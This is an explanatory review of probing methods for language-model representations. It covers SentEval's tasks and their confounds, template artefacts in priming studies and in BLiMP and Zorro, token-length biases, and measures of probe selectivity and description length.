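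The researchers therefore asked crowd workers to judge 1,000 test sentences from each editing task and took the majority vote. The vote was correct for 98.0% of sentences in the swapped-word task, 85.0% in the exchanged-clause task and 81.2% in the replaced-word task. The last two figures are rough because few judgments were left for each sentence. The researchers collected at least ten per sentence but kept only those from workers who scored at least 90% on control sentences. That left an average of 2.9 for exchanged clauses and 2.5 for replaced words.

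### What remains after the controls

The table compares several surface baselines with three versions of the same encoder. Two of the baselines are Naive Bayes classifiers, which add up how strongly each feature is associated with a label. One uses single words as features, and the other uses both words and word pairs. Another baseline averages the words' fastText vectors, which are fixed and learned from large amounts of text. The encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions and keeps the highest value of each dimension across all words. One version has random weights, one was trained to translate English into French, and one was trained to produce the Stanford Parser's trees. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

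| Task | Word counts | Word pairs | Averaged vectors | Untrained encoder | Translation encoder | Parser-trained encoder | Estimated human bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 22.7 | 23.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 93.3 | 100 |
| Word content | 97.8 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 10.3 | 100 |
| Tree depth | 24.1 | 24.6 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 63.8 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | 41.9 | 53.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 89.6 | 84.0 |
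| Bigram shift | 49.5 | 63.8 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 98.0 |
| Tense | 77.7 | 75.9 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | 68.9 | 69.1 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 95.1 | 88.0 |
| Object number | 64.0 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 95.1 | 86.5 |
| Odd man out | 38.0 | 39.9 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Coordination inversion | 50.5 | 55.7 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 71.9 | 85.0 |

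Averaged word vectors score 89.1% on predicting the main verb's tense, although an average can't show which verb belongs to the main clause. When one verb in a sentence is in the past tense, the others usually are too, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense is also the most common one. Word vectors reflect tense, so their average reflects the tense of the majority. Even word counts reach 77.7%, because the other verbs (such as "lied" and "announced") indicate the main verb's tense. Keeping the test set's target verbs out of training doesn't remove the cues from these other verbs.

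Conneau and colleagues don't regard this as a confound, since redundancy is part of natural language. That is fair if the task only tests whether an embedding carries information about tense. But they also state that an encoder must extract the structure of the main clause to solve the task, and the scores can't support that. A probe that always gave the tense of the majority of verbs in a sentence would score 95.2%, and no encoder they tested got above 91.5%. Only sentences whose main verb differs from that majority could show whether an encoder uses the main clause's structure, and they make up fewer than 500 of the 10,000 test items.

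The number tasks are more informative. The target number matches the majority in 75.9% of the sentences for subjects and 78.7% for objects. Averaged vectors score 82.1% on subject number, six points more than a majority rule would, so they must contain some further cue. This is likely the verb form, since "was" and "were" often indicate the subject's number. The translation encoder scores another eight points higher on subjects and nine on objects. Those gains are better evidence of sensitivity to structure than its 0.4-point gain on tense.

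Averaged vectors also do well on top constituents, scoring 68.1% against 41.9% for word counts. The researchers found this more surprising and could only speculate that the vectors carry general features, such as parts of speech, that give clues to the structure. One class, for example, consists of questions such as "How long before you leave us again?", which must contain a word like "how" and often contain an auxiliary verb.

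On the odd man out task, both counting baselines fall well below the 50% expected from guessing. With 10,000 test sentences, chance variation is only about half a point, so a score of 38.0% means the words carry information, but the classifier uses it to predict the wrong label more often than the right one. Conneau and colleagues take the low score for word pairs as confirmation that such pairs don't expose the replaced word, but they don't explain why it is below chance.

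The likely cause is one of the dataset's own controls, which bans replacement words in the training set from being reused as replacements in the test set. Suppose "spoonful" is a replacement in the training set. The classifier learns to associate it with edited sentences, but in the test set it occurs only where it appeared in the original text. The test set's replacement words, in turn, occur in training only in their original places, so the classifier learns to associate them with intact sentences. If so, a control meant to remove a cue created a reversed one, which could also lower a probe's score.

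### Labels made by a parser

The parser-trained encoder scores 95.1% on both number tasks, although the checks found only 88.0% and 86.5% of the sentences correctly annotated. An estimate from 200 sentences has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps of seven and nine points. Conneau and colleagues conclude that the encoder learned to reproduce the parser's errors. They say its high scores on all five parser-labelled tasks are probably an artefact, although its tree-depth score was well below the bound.

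Copying by the encoder can't fully explain the scores above the bound, though. The translation encoder also exceeds the bound on tense and both number tasks, and averaged vectors exceed it on tense, yet neither was exposed to parse trees. The probe itself learns from 100,000 labels that the parser produced. If the parser regularly mislabels a certain kind of sentence, the probe can learn that mistake from any embedding that distinguishes such sentences from others. The smaller gaps may also come from error in the estimated bound. For averaged vectors on tense, the gap is 4.1 points and the standard error is about 2.5.

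Low scores also need careful interpretation. Conneau and colleagues trained another version of the encoder to reproduce its input sentence, which depends on keeping track of the words. It scored only 17.5% on word content, while the untrained version scored 88.8%. They suggest that the information is there but stored in a complex way that their classifier couldn't easily read.

### Encoders that have learned nothing

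The untrained encoder's inputs are fastText vectors, which already reflect a great deal of text, and the probe on top of it is trained on the usual 100,000 sentences. Only the part that combines the words has random weights. Even so, the encoder beats averaged vectors on all ten tasks except word content.

Comparing the untrained encoder with the translation encoder shows how much of each score comes from training. Learning to translate adds ten points on the top constituents task, about seven each on object number and coordination inversion, 0.3 on tense, and nothing on odd man out. So a score far above chance may reveal very little about what an encoder learned.

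An LSTM's structure explains part of the untrained encoder's success. The LSTM multiplies its running vector by the same matrix at every step, so even with random weights, a word's effect on the final vector depends on its position. That would help the encoder detect swapped neighbouring words, a task on which it scores 70.6% and averaged vectors score at chance.

The untrained encoder scores 73.3% on odd man out, compared with 54.2% for averaged vectors. Position shouldn't explain the difference, because the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence. When Conneau and colleagues tracked Skip-Thought and three translation encoders during training, the scores on this task stayed mostly flat. They infer that some other property of the architecture is responsible, but they did not identify it.

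In the 2018 study, every encoder that scored above 56% on this task keeps the maximum of each dimension across the words. LSTMs that keep only their final state scored between 49.6% and 55.6%, with or without training. A maximum can preserve one extreme value that an average would dilute, so it might retain evidence of an out-of-place word. The study did not test this explanation.

A probe on the untrained encoder doesn't judge sentences the way people do. Of the sentences that both judged, 52% had been edited. People called 38% edited, while the probe called 83% edited. Even if the probe caught every edited sentence, it must have wrongly flagged at least 31 of the 48 intact ones in every hundred sentences. It correctly flagged "I didn't come here to reunite you", where "reunite" had replaced "undermine", but the human judges found that sentence acceptable. The researchers could see no clear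 reason for the encoder's errors and left the question to later work.

They also compared the probing scores of more than 40 embeddings with their performance on practical tasks such as sentiment analysis. Word content was the only probing task that correlated positively with all of the practical ones. They took this as a sign that, for the models of the time, the practical tasks required little more than knowing which words a sentence contains. Odd man out and coordination inversion had the next largest numbers of positive correlations.

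### The suite in 2026

Researchers now often use the suite to compare the layers of a single model. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) asked why a language model's middle layers predict brain activity better than its last layers. They trained linear probes on every layer of six OPT and Pythia models. These models have between 125 million and 13 billion parameters and are small and old by current standards. They used sentence length and word content to measure surface information, and the three editing tasks to measure what they call higher-order information.

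Accuracy on the higher-order tasks peaked in the middle layers. Roughly the same layers best predicted brain activity and had vectors that varied along the most independent directions. Surface information became harder to read in later layers.

This use of the suite avoids some of its problems. Every layer receives the same sentences, so a cue in the data could produce a peak in the middle layers only if some layers make the cue easier to read than others. It is also doubtful that bigram shift belongs in the higher-order group, since word pairs alone were enough to score 63.8% on it in 2018. And large models may have seen the intact book sentences during training but not the edited ones, so familiarity could reveal which sentences were edited. Conneau and colleagues guarded against this by leaving the probing sentences out of the book corpus when they trained their own Skip-Thought encoder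 on it.

The tasks have also changed somewhat as researchers have reused them. Cheng and colleagues describe sentence length as having three classes instead of six, and odd man out as replacing a noun with a random noun, without mentioning verbs or matched word pairs. Scores from different studies may therefore not be comparable, even when the tasks have the same name.

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, translated four of the tasks into French and Chinese: sentence length, tree depth, top constituents and coordination inversion. Translation usually changes the number of words, so they recounted the tokens using word boundaries suited to each language and reassigned the length labels. They also report recomputing labels that depend on syntax, but describe the procedure only for length.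 New labels can also break the original controls. Tree depth may be independent of sentence length in the English set but not in its Chinese translation, so the balance needs to be checked again in each language.

Zeroing the 1% of a model's parameters that matter most across the three languages lowered accuracy on every translated task in every language, with the largest drops on top constituents and coordination inversion. But in one model, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. When a model is that badly damaged, lower probing scores are little evidence of what those particular parameters do.

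Sampling sentences separately in each language avoids translation problems. *SCWAD-probing-data*, a collection for Polish and English, takes its sentences from parsed corpora using rules based on Universal Dependencies, a scheme for annotating grammar in many languages.

Larger benchmarks also include the suite, and a broken task is easy to overlook in them. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, ran all ten tasks in a benchmark of 216. On sentence length, four models scored exactly 0.048 with each of three kinds of embedding. If the measure is macro F1, as several other values in their results suggest, a probe that always gives the same answer would get this score. F1 combines the share of a class that the probe finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right, and macro F1 averages this over the classes. With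 six equal classes and one constant answer, F1 is 2/7 for one class and 0 for the other five, so the average is 0.048. The score therefore suggests that the probe failed, and it isn't evidence about the embeddings.

Their results for odd man out show how little newer models have improved on the suite's hardest items. With averaged token vectors, BERT and RoBERTa scored 0.62 and 0.63, and DeBERTa and Electra scored 0.74 and 0.73. These scores can't be compared directly with the 2018 results, because the measure is different and the probes are linear, but they are not obviously better than the untrained LSTM's 73.3%. Electra also had an advantage on this task, because it was trained to detect words that another model had substituted.

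In *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026) built an encoder that combines word vectors step by step along a parse tree. They excluded the bigram shift and odd-man-out tasks because half the sentences in each are not fluent, which can cause parsing errors. This reason is weaker for odd man out, since exchanging one noun for another usually leaves the grammar intact, and human judges mistook many of the edited sentences for originals.

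They also left word content out of their averages, calling it an outlier because recent models do worse on it than simple word counts and because its 1,000 classes make overfitting more likely. Over the remaining seven tasks, their best encoder averages 81.9%, higher than every other encoder in the comparison. With word content included, it would average 76.8%, behind the 78.3% of SBERT-WK, an encoder derived from BERT.

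The redundancy in the tense task is as visible in these results as it was in 2018. Averaged GloVe vectors, which are fixed like fastText's, score 84.3% on tense, and averaged vectors from the large language model Llama score 85.5%. On coordination inversion, where counting past-tense verbs doesn't help, the GloVe averages score 54.7% and the Llama averages score 74.9%.

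## The case against templates

In the SentEval suite, averaged word vectors score well on tense because ordinary sentences contain redundant cues to it. Researchers turned to templates to remove these cues, but critics argue that templates introduce regularities of their own. A template repeats a single sentence type, along with any accidental patterns in it, whereas ordinary text mixes many types, most of them rare.

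In *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, Kodner and Gupta (2020) argue that researchers must run a system without grammar on every test they build, because if such a system can pass, passing shows nothing about grammar. They say that researchers often don't do this. Their criticism also applies to corpus sentences that researchers select for fitting a frame.

### A priming study

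Kodner and Gupta made their case by re-running the study in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations in Neural Language Models* (Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen, 2019). Priming is an effect from psychology. After reading sentences like "the boy threw the ball to the dog", people expect "the lawyer sent the letter to the client" more than "the lawyer sent the client the letter". Psychologists use the strength of the effect to judge which sentences people represent in similar ways.

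Prasad and colleagues did the same with language models. Their templates produced sentences with seven structures. They trained an existing model further on 20 sentences of one structure, then measured how much the surprisal of 50 new sentences fell. Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, so if a word's probability rises from 1% to 2%, its surprisal falls by about 0.69.

| Structure | Example | Function words besides "the" |
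|---|---|---|
| Full object relative | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country | that |
| Reduced object relative | The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the country | none |
| Full passive relative | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the country | that, was, by |
| Reduced passive relative | The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country | by |
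| Active subject relative | The employee that welcomed the conspiracy searched the buildings | that |
| Object-matched coordination | The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country | and |
| Subject-matched coordination | The employee welcomed the conspiracy and searched the buildings | and |

The researchers knew that a model could adapt to irrelevant features, such as "that" being the third word, so they varied singular and plural nouns and added optional adjectives and adverbs. The 20 training sentences shared only function words and some modifiers with the 50 test sentences. They ran the experiment on 75 LSTMs of five sizes, trained on 2, 10 or 20 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

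Surprisal can drop further for sentences that start out more surprising, so the researchers fitted a regression line that predicts the drop from the initial surprisal and subtracted the predicted drop. The remainder is the adaptation effect. For all seven structures, it was larger on new sentences of the same structure than on sentences with the same content words in another structure. Relative clauses also primed other kinds of relative clause more than they primed coordination. Prasad and colleagues concluded that the models' representations follow a hierarchy that a linguist would recognise.

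### The same result without grammar

Kodner and Gupta first replaced the LSTMs with n-gram models that count runs of up to four words. Twenty extra sentences hardly change counts from a large corpus, so they trained 20 small models on separate parts of a smaller corpus. The adaptation effect was larger for the same structure in six of the seven types, and the difference was statistically significant in all of those except object-matched coordination. Full passive relatives showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

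The second test used the original LSTMs but shuffled the words within each of the 20 training sentences, leaving the test sentences intact. Six of the seven types again showed the expected pattern, but this time the exception was subject-matched coordination. Full passive relatives, the type on which the n-gram models had failed, showed the largest relative difference.

"That the" occurs in every full object relative and never in an active subject relative, so an n-gram model can tell them apart by counting word pairs. Kodner and Gupta attribute the result with shuffled words to vocabulary. They argue that because the templates produce plausible sentences, words that suit one structure may behave alike elsewhere too. Function words offer a simpler explanation. Prasad and colleagues gave the seven versions of a sentence nearly the same content words, but the function words differ. Full passive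 relatives contain "that", "was" and "by", and twenty shuffled sentences containing those words make them more probable.

The shuffled test also doesn't clearly show what a system without grammar can do, because its LSTMs were trained on ordinary text and may have learned a good deal of grammar from it. Shuffling removes structure only from the 20 sentences, so the test shows that words alone can prime a model. Only the n-gram models show that a system unable to represent grammar can reproduce most of the pattern.

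### How large an effect is large enough?

Both effects were smaller than the original, which came from LSTMs trained on intact sentences. The effect with shuffled words was about ten times that of the n-gram models. A defender of the priming study could say that grammar explains the rest of the original effect.

Kodner and Gupta reply that Prasad and colleagues never said how large an effect had to be. Prasad and colleagues required only a reliable difference, and the baselines produced reliable differences too. Kodner and Gupta suspect that word order and vocabulary together account for the whole effect, since their two tests failed on different types. But they did not build a system that combines the two, and the n-gram models had different training data, so nobody can simply subtract one effect from another. Their result shows that priming is not enough to conclude that the model represents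 grammar, but it remains unknown how much of the effect grammar might explain.

The original study did have a baseline. Prasad and colleagues ran untrained networks, which had seen only the 20 sentences and could only have learned function words. They divided the average effect within a class of sentences by the average effect outside it, and compared this ratio between trained and untrained networks. The trained networks had a higher ratio for particular types of relative clause, and for the distinction between full and reduced ones. For relative clauses as a whole, their ratio was no higher, which the researchers attributed to the word "and", which occurs in every coordination sentence and in none of the others. So the researchers had already found one of their study's artefacts. An untrained network is a weak baseline, though, because it has had no chance to learn which words usually occur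 together.

Part of the finding held up in later work with tighter controls. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) controlled for word overlap and similarity in meaning between the priming sentence and its target, and most of the models still showed some priming for most constructions.

Kodner and Gupta suggest that future tests use grammatical nonsense, which would weaken the link between vocabulary and structure. Ettinger and colleagues had valued odd sentences for a similar reason. Some of the priming sentences were already nonsense, such as "The equation reviewed the physicists and challenged the method", although Kodner and Gupta describe them all as plausible. More radically, they suggest dropping templates and putting difficult constructions into natural tasks such as question answering, where a system without grammar should get the answer wrong.

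### A probe on BLiMP

The priming study measured a model's predictions, but Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022) raised the same objection about trained probes in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*. They trained a probe with one hidden layer of 100 units to label single sentences, using vectors from every layer of BERT and GPT-2. For grammaticality, they split up the minimal pairs in BLiMP, so that each of its 67 sets became 1,000 acceptable and 1,000 unacceptable sentences.

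Bhattacharya and colleagues tested a baseline that replaced the language model with TF-IDF word weights. It was nearly perfect on most of BLiMP's semantics sets and failed on only seven of the 26 syntax sets. Those seven are the syntax sets where a probe could reveal something about the models, and there BERT's accuracy climbs steeply from the second or third layer, while GPT-2's does not. The researchers conclude that template-based datasets are unsuitable for probing when they contain artefacts that let such a baseline succeed.

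Two of BLiMP's contrasts show why the baseline does well on some sets and fails on others. "Mary can declare there to be some ladders falling" is acceptable. Replacing "declare" with "entreat" makes it unacceptable, because one can only entreat somebody, and "there" refers to nobody. The template takes the verbs for acceptable sentences from one list and the verbs for unacceptable sentences from another, so within this set "entreat" appears only in unacceptable sentences. A classifier can learn that from the labels without learning what "there" does in the sentence.

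The other contrast concerns "this" and "these":

| Phrase | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| this sketch | yes |
| this sketches | no |
| these sketches | yes |
| these sketch | no |

As with the four professor sentences, the answer depends only on the combination of words, so a linear classifier on word counts can't find it. Bhattacharya and colleagues fed the word weights into a classifier with a hidden layer, which could in principle learn the combinations. But it would have to learn separately for every noun whether it goes with "this" or "these". If a model's vectors mark all plurals in a similar way, the probe doesn't have to learn each noun separately, so a score well above the baseline is evidence about the vectors.

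### Pairs and single sentences

Warstadt and colleagues designed BLiMP to test which sentence of a pair a language model prefers, not to train classifiers. They rejected trained classifiers because one cannot separate what an encoder knows from what the classifier learns from the labels. In the intended test, the model gets no labels showing that "entreat" marks the bad sentences, so if it prefers "declare there to be", it has learned to do so from ordinary text. The near-perfect baseline scores are therefore no evidence that BLiMP inflates language models' scores in that test.

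Comparison within pairs can also mislead, because the acceptable word or phrase may be the more common one. Warstadt and colleagues checked for this with a 5-gram model, which scored 61.2% overall on BLiMP. They took this as a sign that local word statistics probably can't solve the benchmark. That is fair for BLiMP as a whole but less so for some of its parts. The 5-gram model scored 79.5% on irregular verb forms, not far below GPT-2's 84.1%. On argument structure (which verbs can take an object, for instance), it scored 71.9%, ahead of the 69.5% scored by Transformer-XL, a much more powerful model.

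The advice to avoid template data for probing is also broader than the evidence supports. The problem is training a probe on one set at a time when one word list appears with only one label. Some BLiMP sets reverse each other's labels. In one, "Brett knew what many waiters find" is acceptable and the version with "that" is not. In another, the clause after the verb is complete, so "that" is right and the question word is wrong. A probe trained on either set alone can predict the label from that single word, but a probe that has to learn both sets at once must use the word together with the clause that follows it.

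Mirror-image sets also reveal a crude bias in an untuned language model. BabyBERTa, a small model trained on speech to children, scored 90.9% where "that" was right and 29.1% where it was wrong. It apparently picks "that" in most cases, whatever comes next, so the average of 60% is a better summary than either score. Researchers who probe with sets that have no mirror image still need the word-count baseline.

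Such failures also occur without templates. Bhattacharya and colleagues also probed for ambiguity, using 461 image captions that contain an ambiguous verb and 461 random ones, all written by people. In one case they report, their probe was 75% accurate, 9.2 points below the word-weight baseline. Words such as "man" and "woman" helped the baseline tell the two groups apart.

Their test of sentence complexity looks much better, with a probe at 86%, 38 points above a baseline at about chance (48%). But the complex English sentences average 24.8 words and the simple ones 14.0, and the researchers note that length alone could encode the label. Their baseline evidently could not use length. A classifier given only the number of words might have closed much of the gap, so the margin is hard to interpret until somebody runs one.

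Researchers continued to train probes on BLiMP's labels after 2022. *Decoding Probing* (2024) does so for GPT-2, ELMo and GloVe. GloVe gives each word the same vector in every context, so its scores can serve as a surface baseline for the other two. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) instead trains probes to recover a sentence's grammatical tree, and uses BLiMP's acceptable sentences only to check whether the tree contains the critical link, such as the one between a subject and its verb. Because these probes aren't trained on BLiMP's labels, they can't learn to treat the word "entreat" as a sign that a sentence is unacceptable.

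### The same few structures

Sentences generated from one template all test the same structure, however many there are. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (again including Kodner) examined how little variety this leaves in BLiMP. Four of its six sets on subject-verb agreement put the verb right next to its subject. The other two insert a distracting noun, as in "the sisters of Cheryl bake", but the subject is always the first noun, so a model can pass by making the verb agree with the first noun. In the sets on words like "himself", each sentence contains only one noun that the word could refer to.

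They also studied Zorro, a template benchmark of 23 sets that uses words common in speech to children. To test how well surface patterns alone can identify the acceptable sentence, they wrote a simple rule for every set. In one Zorro set, the acceptable sentence is always the one whose third-last word is "the". In another, it is the one that contains "more" or "fewer". The rules averaged 94.0% on Zorro and 84.4% on BLiMP.

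Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote their rules knowing the correct answers, and they do not claim that language models use anything like them. A model that only compares probabilities cannot discover that "the" as the third-to-last word counts as correct, but a probe trained on the labels can. The rules are therefore a more direct threat to probing than to the benchmarks' intended use.

There is evidence in one case that models do not rely on a spelling rule. The rule checks that "these" goes with a plural noun by looking for a final "s". It scores 95% or more on BLiMP's sets with regular nouns but between 68% and 75% on those with irregular nouns such as "cacti" and "theses". Warstadt and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL lost less than 1.3 points on irregular forms.

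Vázquez Martínez and colleagues then trained two 5-gram models, one on words and one on parts of speech, on the same child-directed speech as BabyBERTa. At least one of the two beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 Zorro sets and about a third of the BLiMP sets. The Zorro result is more informative because BabyBERTa averages 78.9% there, whereas its 60.7% average on BLiMP is close enough to chance to be easy to beat.

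Two of their supporting arguments are weak. They credit a joint system with every pair that either 5-gram model gets right, and treat its scores of 83% on Zorro and 68% on BLiMP as another sign of surface cues, but two systems guessing independently would score 75% by that method. They also argue that Zorro is the easier benchmark because a 5-gram model scores 78.9% on it, but their results list that score for BabyBERTa. The word-level 5-gram model scored 63.4% on Zorro and 50.7% on BLiMP, which still suggests that Zorro is easier, although its simpler vocabulary may explain part of the difference.

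As a replacement they recommend the LI-Adger set, whose sentences linguists wrote by hand. It covers far more constructions, with 519 sentence types and eight plausible sentences for each. Even with this variety, a model that counts three-word sequences, with its scores corrected for length and word frequency, did about as well as BabyBERTa.

Researchers still use template benchmarks and are still making new ones. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes PoSH-Bench, a 2026 benchmark with 4,500 generated pairs. High scores have become common on the older benchmarks. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), which collects BLiMP results from 25 papers, reports that the best transformer equals or exceeds people in 7 of 11 categories. Such high scores make it more important to know how well a surface model would do. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual benchmark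 for words like "ever", publishes 5-gram scores for each language, which average 63.2%.

### Counting tokens

A language model computes a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1, so the score tends to favour the shorter sentence. The sentences in each BLiMP pair have the same number of vocabulary entries, but they can differ in characters and tokens. For example, BLiMP pairs the acceptable "Carlos said that Lori helped him" with the unacceptable "Carlos said that Lori helped himself". Always choosing the shorter sentence scores 100% on two sets that test such pronouns.

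Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, as *CxMP* (2026) does in its benchmark of grammatical constructions and their meanings, replaces one bias with another. *Under the Influence* (2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "only" into "on" and "ly" but leaves "even" whole. If a sentence has five other tokens with a log-probability of −3 each, and "even" adds −6, the total is −21 and the average over six tokens is −3.5. If "on" also adds −6 and the easily predicted "ly" adds only −0.1, the version with "only" has a total of −21.1 and an average over seven tokens of about −3.0. The average clearly favours "only", although the sums are almost equal.

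Both biases affected that study's results. Its tokenizer splits "himself" but not the other reflexives, so some pairs passed too easily under summed scores. For words like "ever", the acceptable sentence was longer because it contained the extra word that permits them, and one comparison model passed spuriously under averaged scores. Looking only at the critical word doesn't help if the tokenizer splits it.

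*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) found less cause for concern about token counts. Splitting a word need not lower its probability, since the probabilities of the pieces multiply to that of the whole. In the study's sentence pairs, token counts differed between preferred and rejected sentences for some models, but in no consistent direction. Both findings can be right, because differences in token count may largely cancel out in a varied collection of sentences, while a template that always puts "himself" in the unacceptable sentence repeats the same difference in every pair.

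### Artefacts and the baselines that expose them

The last two rows of the table come from sentences that people wrote. The others come from templates.

| Cue | How construction creates it | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A single word, such as "entreat" | The template has a separate word list for each label | A classifier on word counts or TF-IDF weights |
| Neighbouring words, such as "that the" | Every sentence of a type repeats the same sequence | An n-gram model |
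| Function words in any order, such as "was" and "by" | Each structure needs its own function words | Training on shuffled sentences |
| A word in a fixed position, such as a third-last "the" | The frame puts each phrase in the same place | A one-line rule about position |
| The first noun is always the subject | Distracting nouns only ever follow the subject | The rule "agree with the first noun" |
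| A final "s" on plural nouns | The word list contains only regular nouns | A spelling rule, and a second test on irregular nouns |
| A more common word or phrase in the acceptable sentence | The word lists differ in frequency | An n-gram model that compares the two sentences |
| Fewer characters or tokens | The contrasting words differ in length, as "him" and "himself" do | The rule "choose the shorter sentence", and a comparison of summed with averaged scores |
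| Sentence length | People rate long sentences as more complex | A classifier that sees only length |
| Topic words, such as "man" and "woman" | The two classes come from different groups of captions | A classifier on word counts or TF-IDF weights |

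## Is the fault in the sentences or in the classifier?

Bhattacharya and colleagues blamed the sentences when word weights alone solved many of BLiMP's sets. Other researchers blame the classifier, arguing that a probe with enough weights and training data can learn a task by itself, regardless of the encoder. They therefore recommend restraining the probe, or at least measuring what it can learn unaided. Their opponents reply that an ordinary probe is informative enough once the data contain no leaks. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from probes that label single words, and not all of it applies to sentence embeddings.

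### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a vector preserves everything in the text, a strong enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. They devised control tasks to measure the probe's ability to do this. In the real task, part-of-speech tagging, the probe receives the vector of one word in a sentence and predicts the word's class, such as noun or verb. In the control task, a program randomly assigns one class to each word in the vocabulary. If it assigns "adverb" to "dog", then "dog" counts as an adverb in every training and test sentence. No encoder can have learned these labels from text, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

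Suppose there are three equally common classes, and 90% of the words in the test set also occur in the training set. On the control task, a probe that memorises perfectly scores 93.3%, because it gets those 90% right and a third of the rest by chance. A probe that can't memorise scores 33.3%. If both score 95% on the real task, subtracting their control scores gives selectivities of 1.7 and 61.7 points. The second probe must have found something in the vectors that holds across words, and the first may have too, but we can't tell from its score.

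Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 LSTM language model. The real task had 45 classes.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the control task. Cutting it to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity. These results are a good reason not to credit ELMo with the small gains that a bigger probe brings. However, low selectivity shows only that the probe could have memorised the words.

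The same linear probe scored slightly lower on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity rose to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with tagging because most words usually appear as a single part of speech. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) also warns that a probe for grammatical category may be detecting word identity.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the method. The probe's control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2% even though the probe had not changed, so control accuracy depends on the encoder as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method on similar grounds. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective of the probes the paper compared, although the paper's other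 tests had suggested the opposite.

### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of restraining the probe. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a vector R and a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A real probe leaves at least as much uncertainty as an ideal one, so its result is a lower bound on the information the vector carries about the label. The best available probe gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues add that memorising words is part of knowing a language, and that choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising.

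They point out an awkward consequence of their argument. An encoder such as BERT almost never gives two different sentences the same vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them. We therefore know, before training any probe, that the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same holds for an encoder that produces one vector per sentence, as long as no two sentences get the same vector. An average of fixed word vectors fails this condition because it ignores word order, so it still makes sense to ask whether such an average contains the information at all.

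Most others care about how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction needs a proper definition but don't offer one. Their experiments show why it matters. They trained strong probes on multilingual BERT and on fastText's fixed word vectors in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as the fixed ones, yet BERT did better on part-of-speech tagging in only five languages, so the probes must have missed some of the information in its vectors. On grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT did better in all eleven languages. In English, its lead was about 12% of the total uncertainty.

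### Counting the cost in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure of how difficult it is to predict labels from vectors with a probe. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. With two labels, a chance guess (p = 0.5) takes 1 bit, and a prediction with p = 0.9 takes about 0.15. Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

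One method counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Another, the online code, avoids sending them. Alice first sends a small block of labels without using a model. She and the receiver then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode and decode a larger second block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until all the labels have been sent. If a probe can learn a pattern from few examples, it saves bits early and the full message is short. Random labels for words take many examples to learn, so the message is long even if the final accuracy is high.

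On ELMo's fixed word vectors, the layer below the two contextual ones, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on the control task's random labels (96.3%) than on real part-of-speech tags (93.7%). Accuracy alone would suggest that the random labels were better encoded. Description length, measured with the online code, gave the opposite ranking, with 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random labels. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

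The measure also separated trained from untrained encoders more clearly than accuracy did. In a second experiment, on grammatical relations, probes scored 94.0% on ELMo's first layer and 90.3% on a version with random weights above the word vectors, but the online code was 43% longer for the random version.

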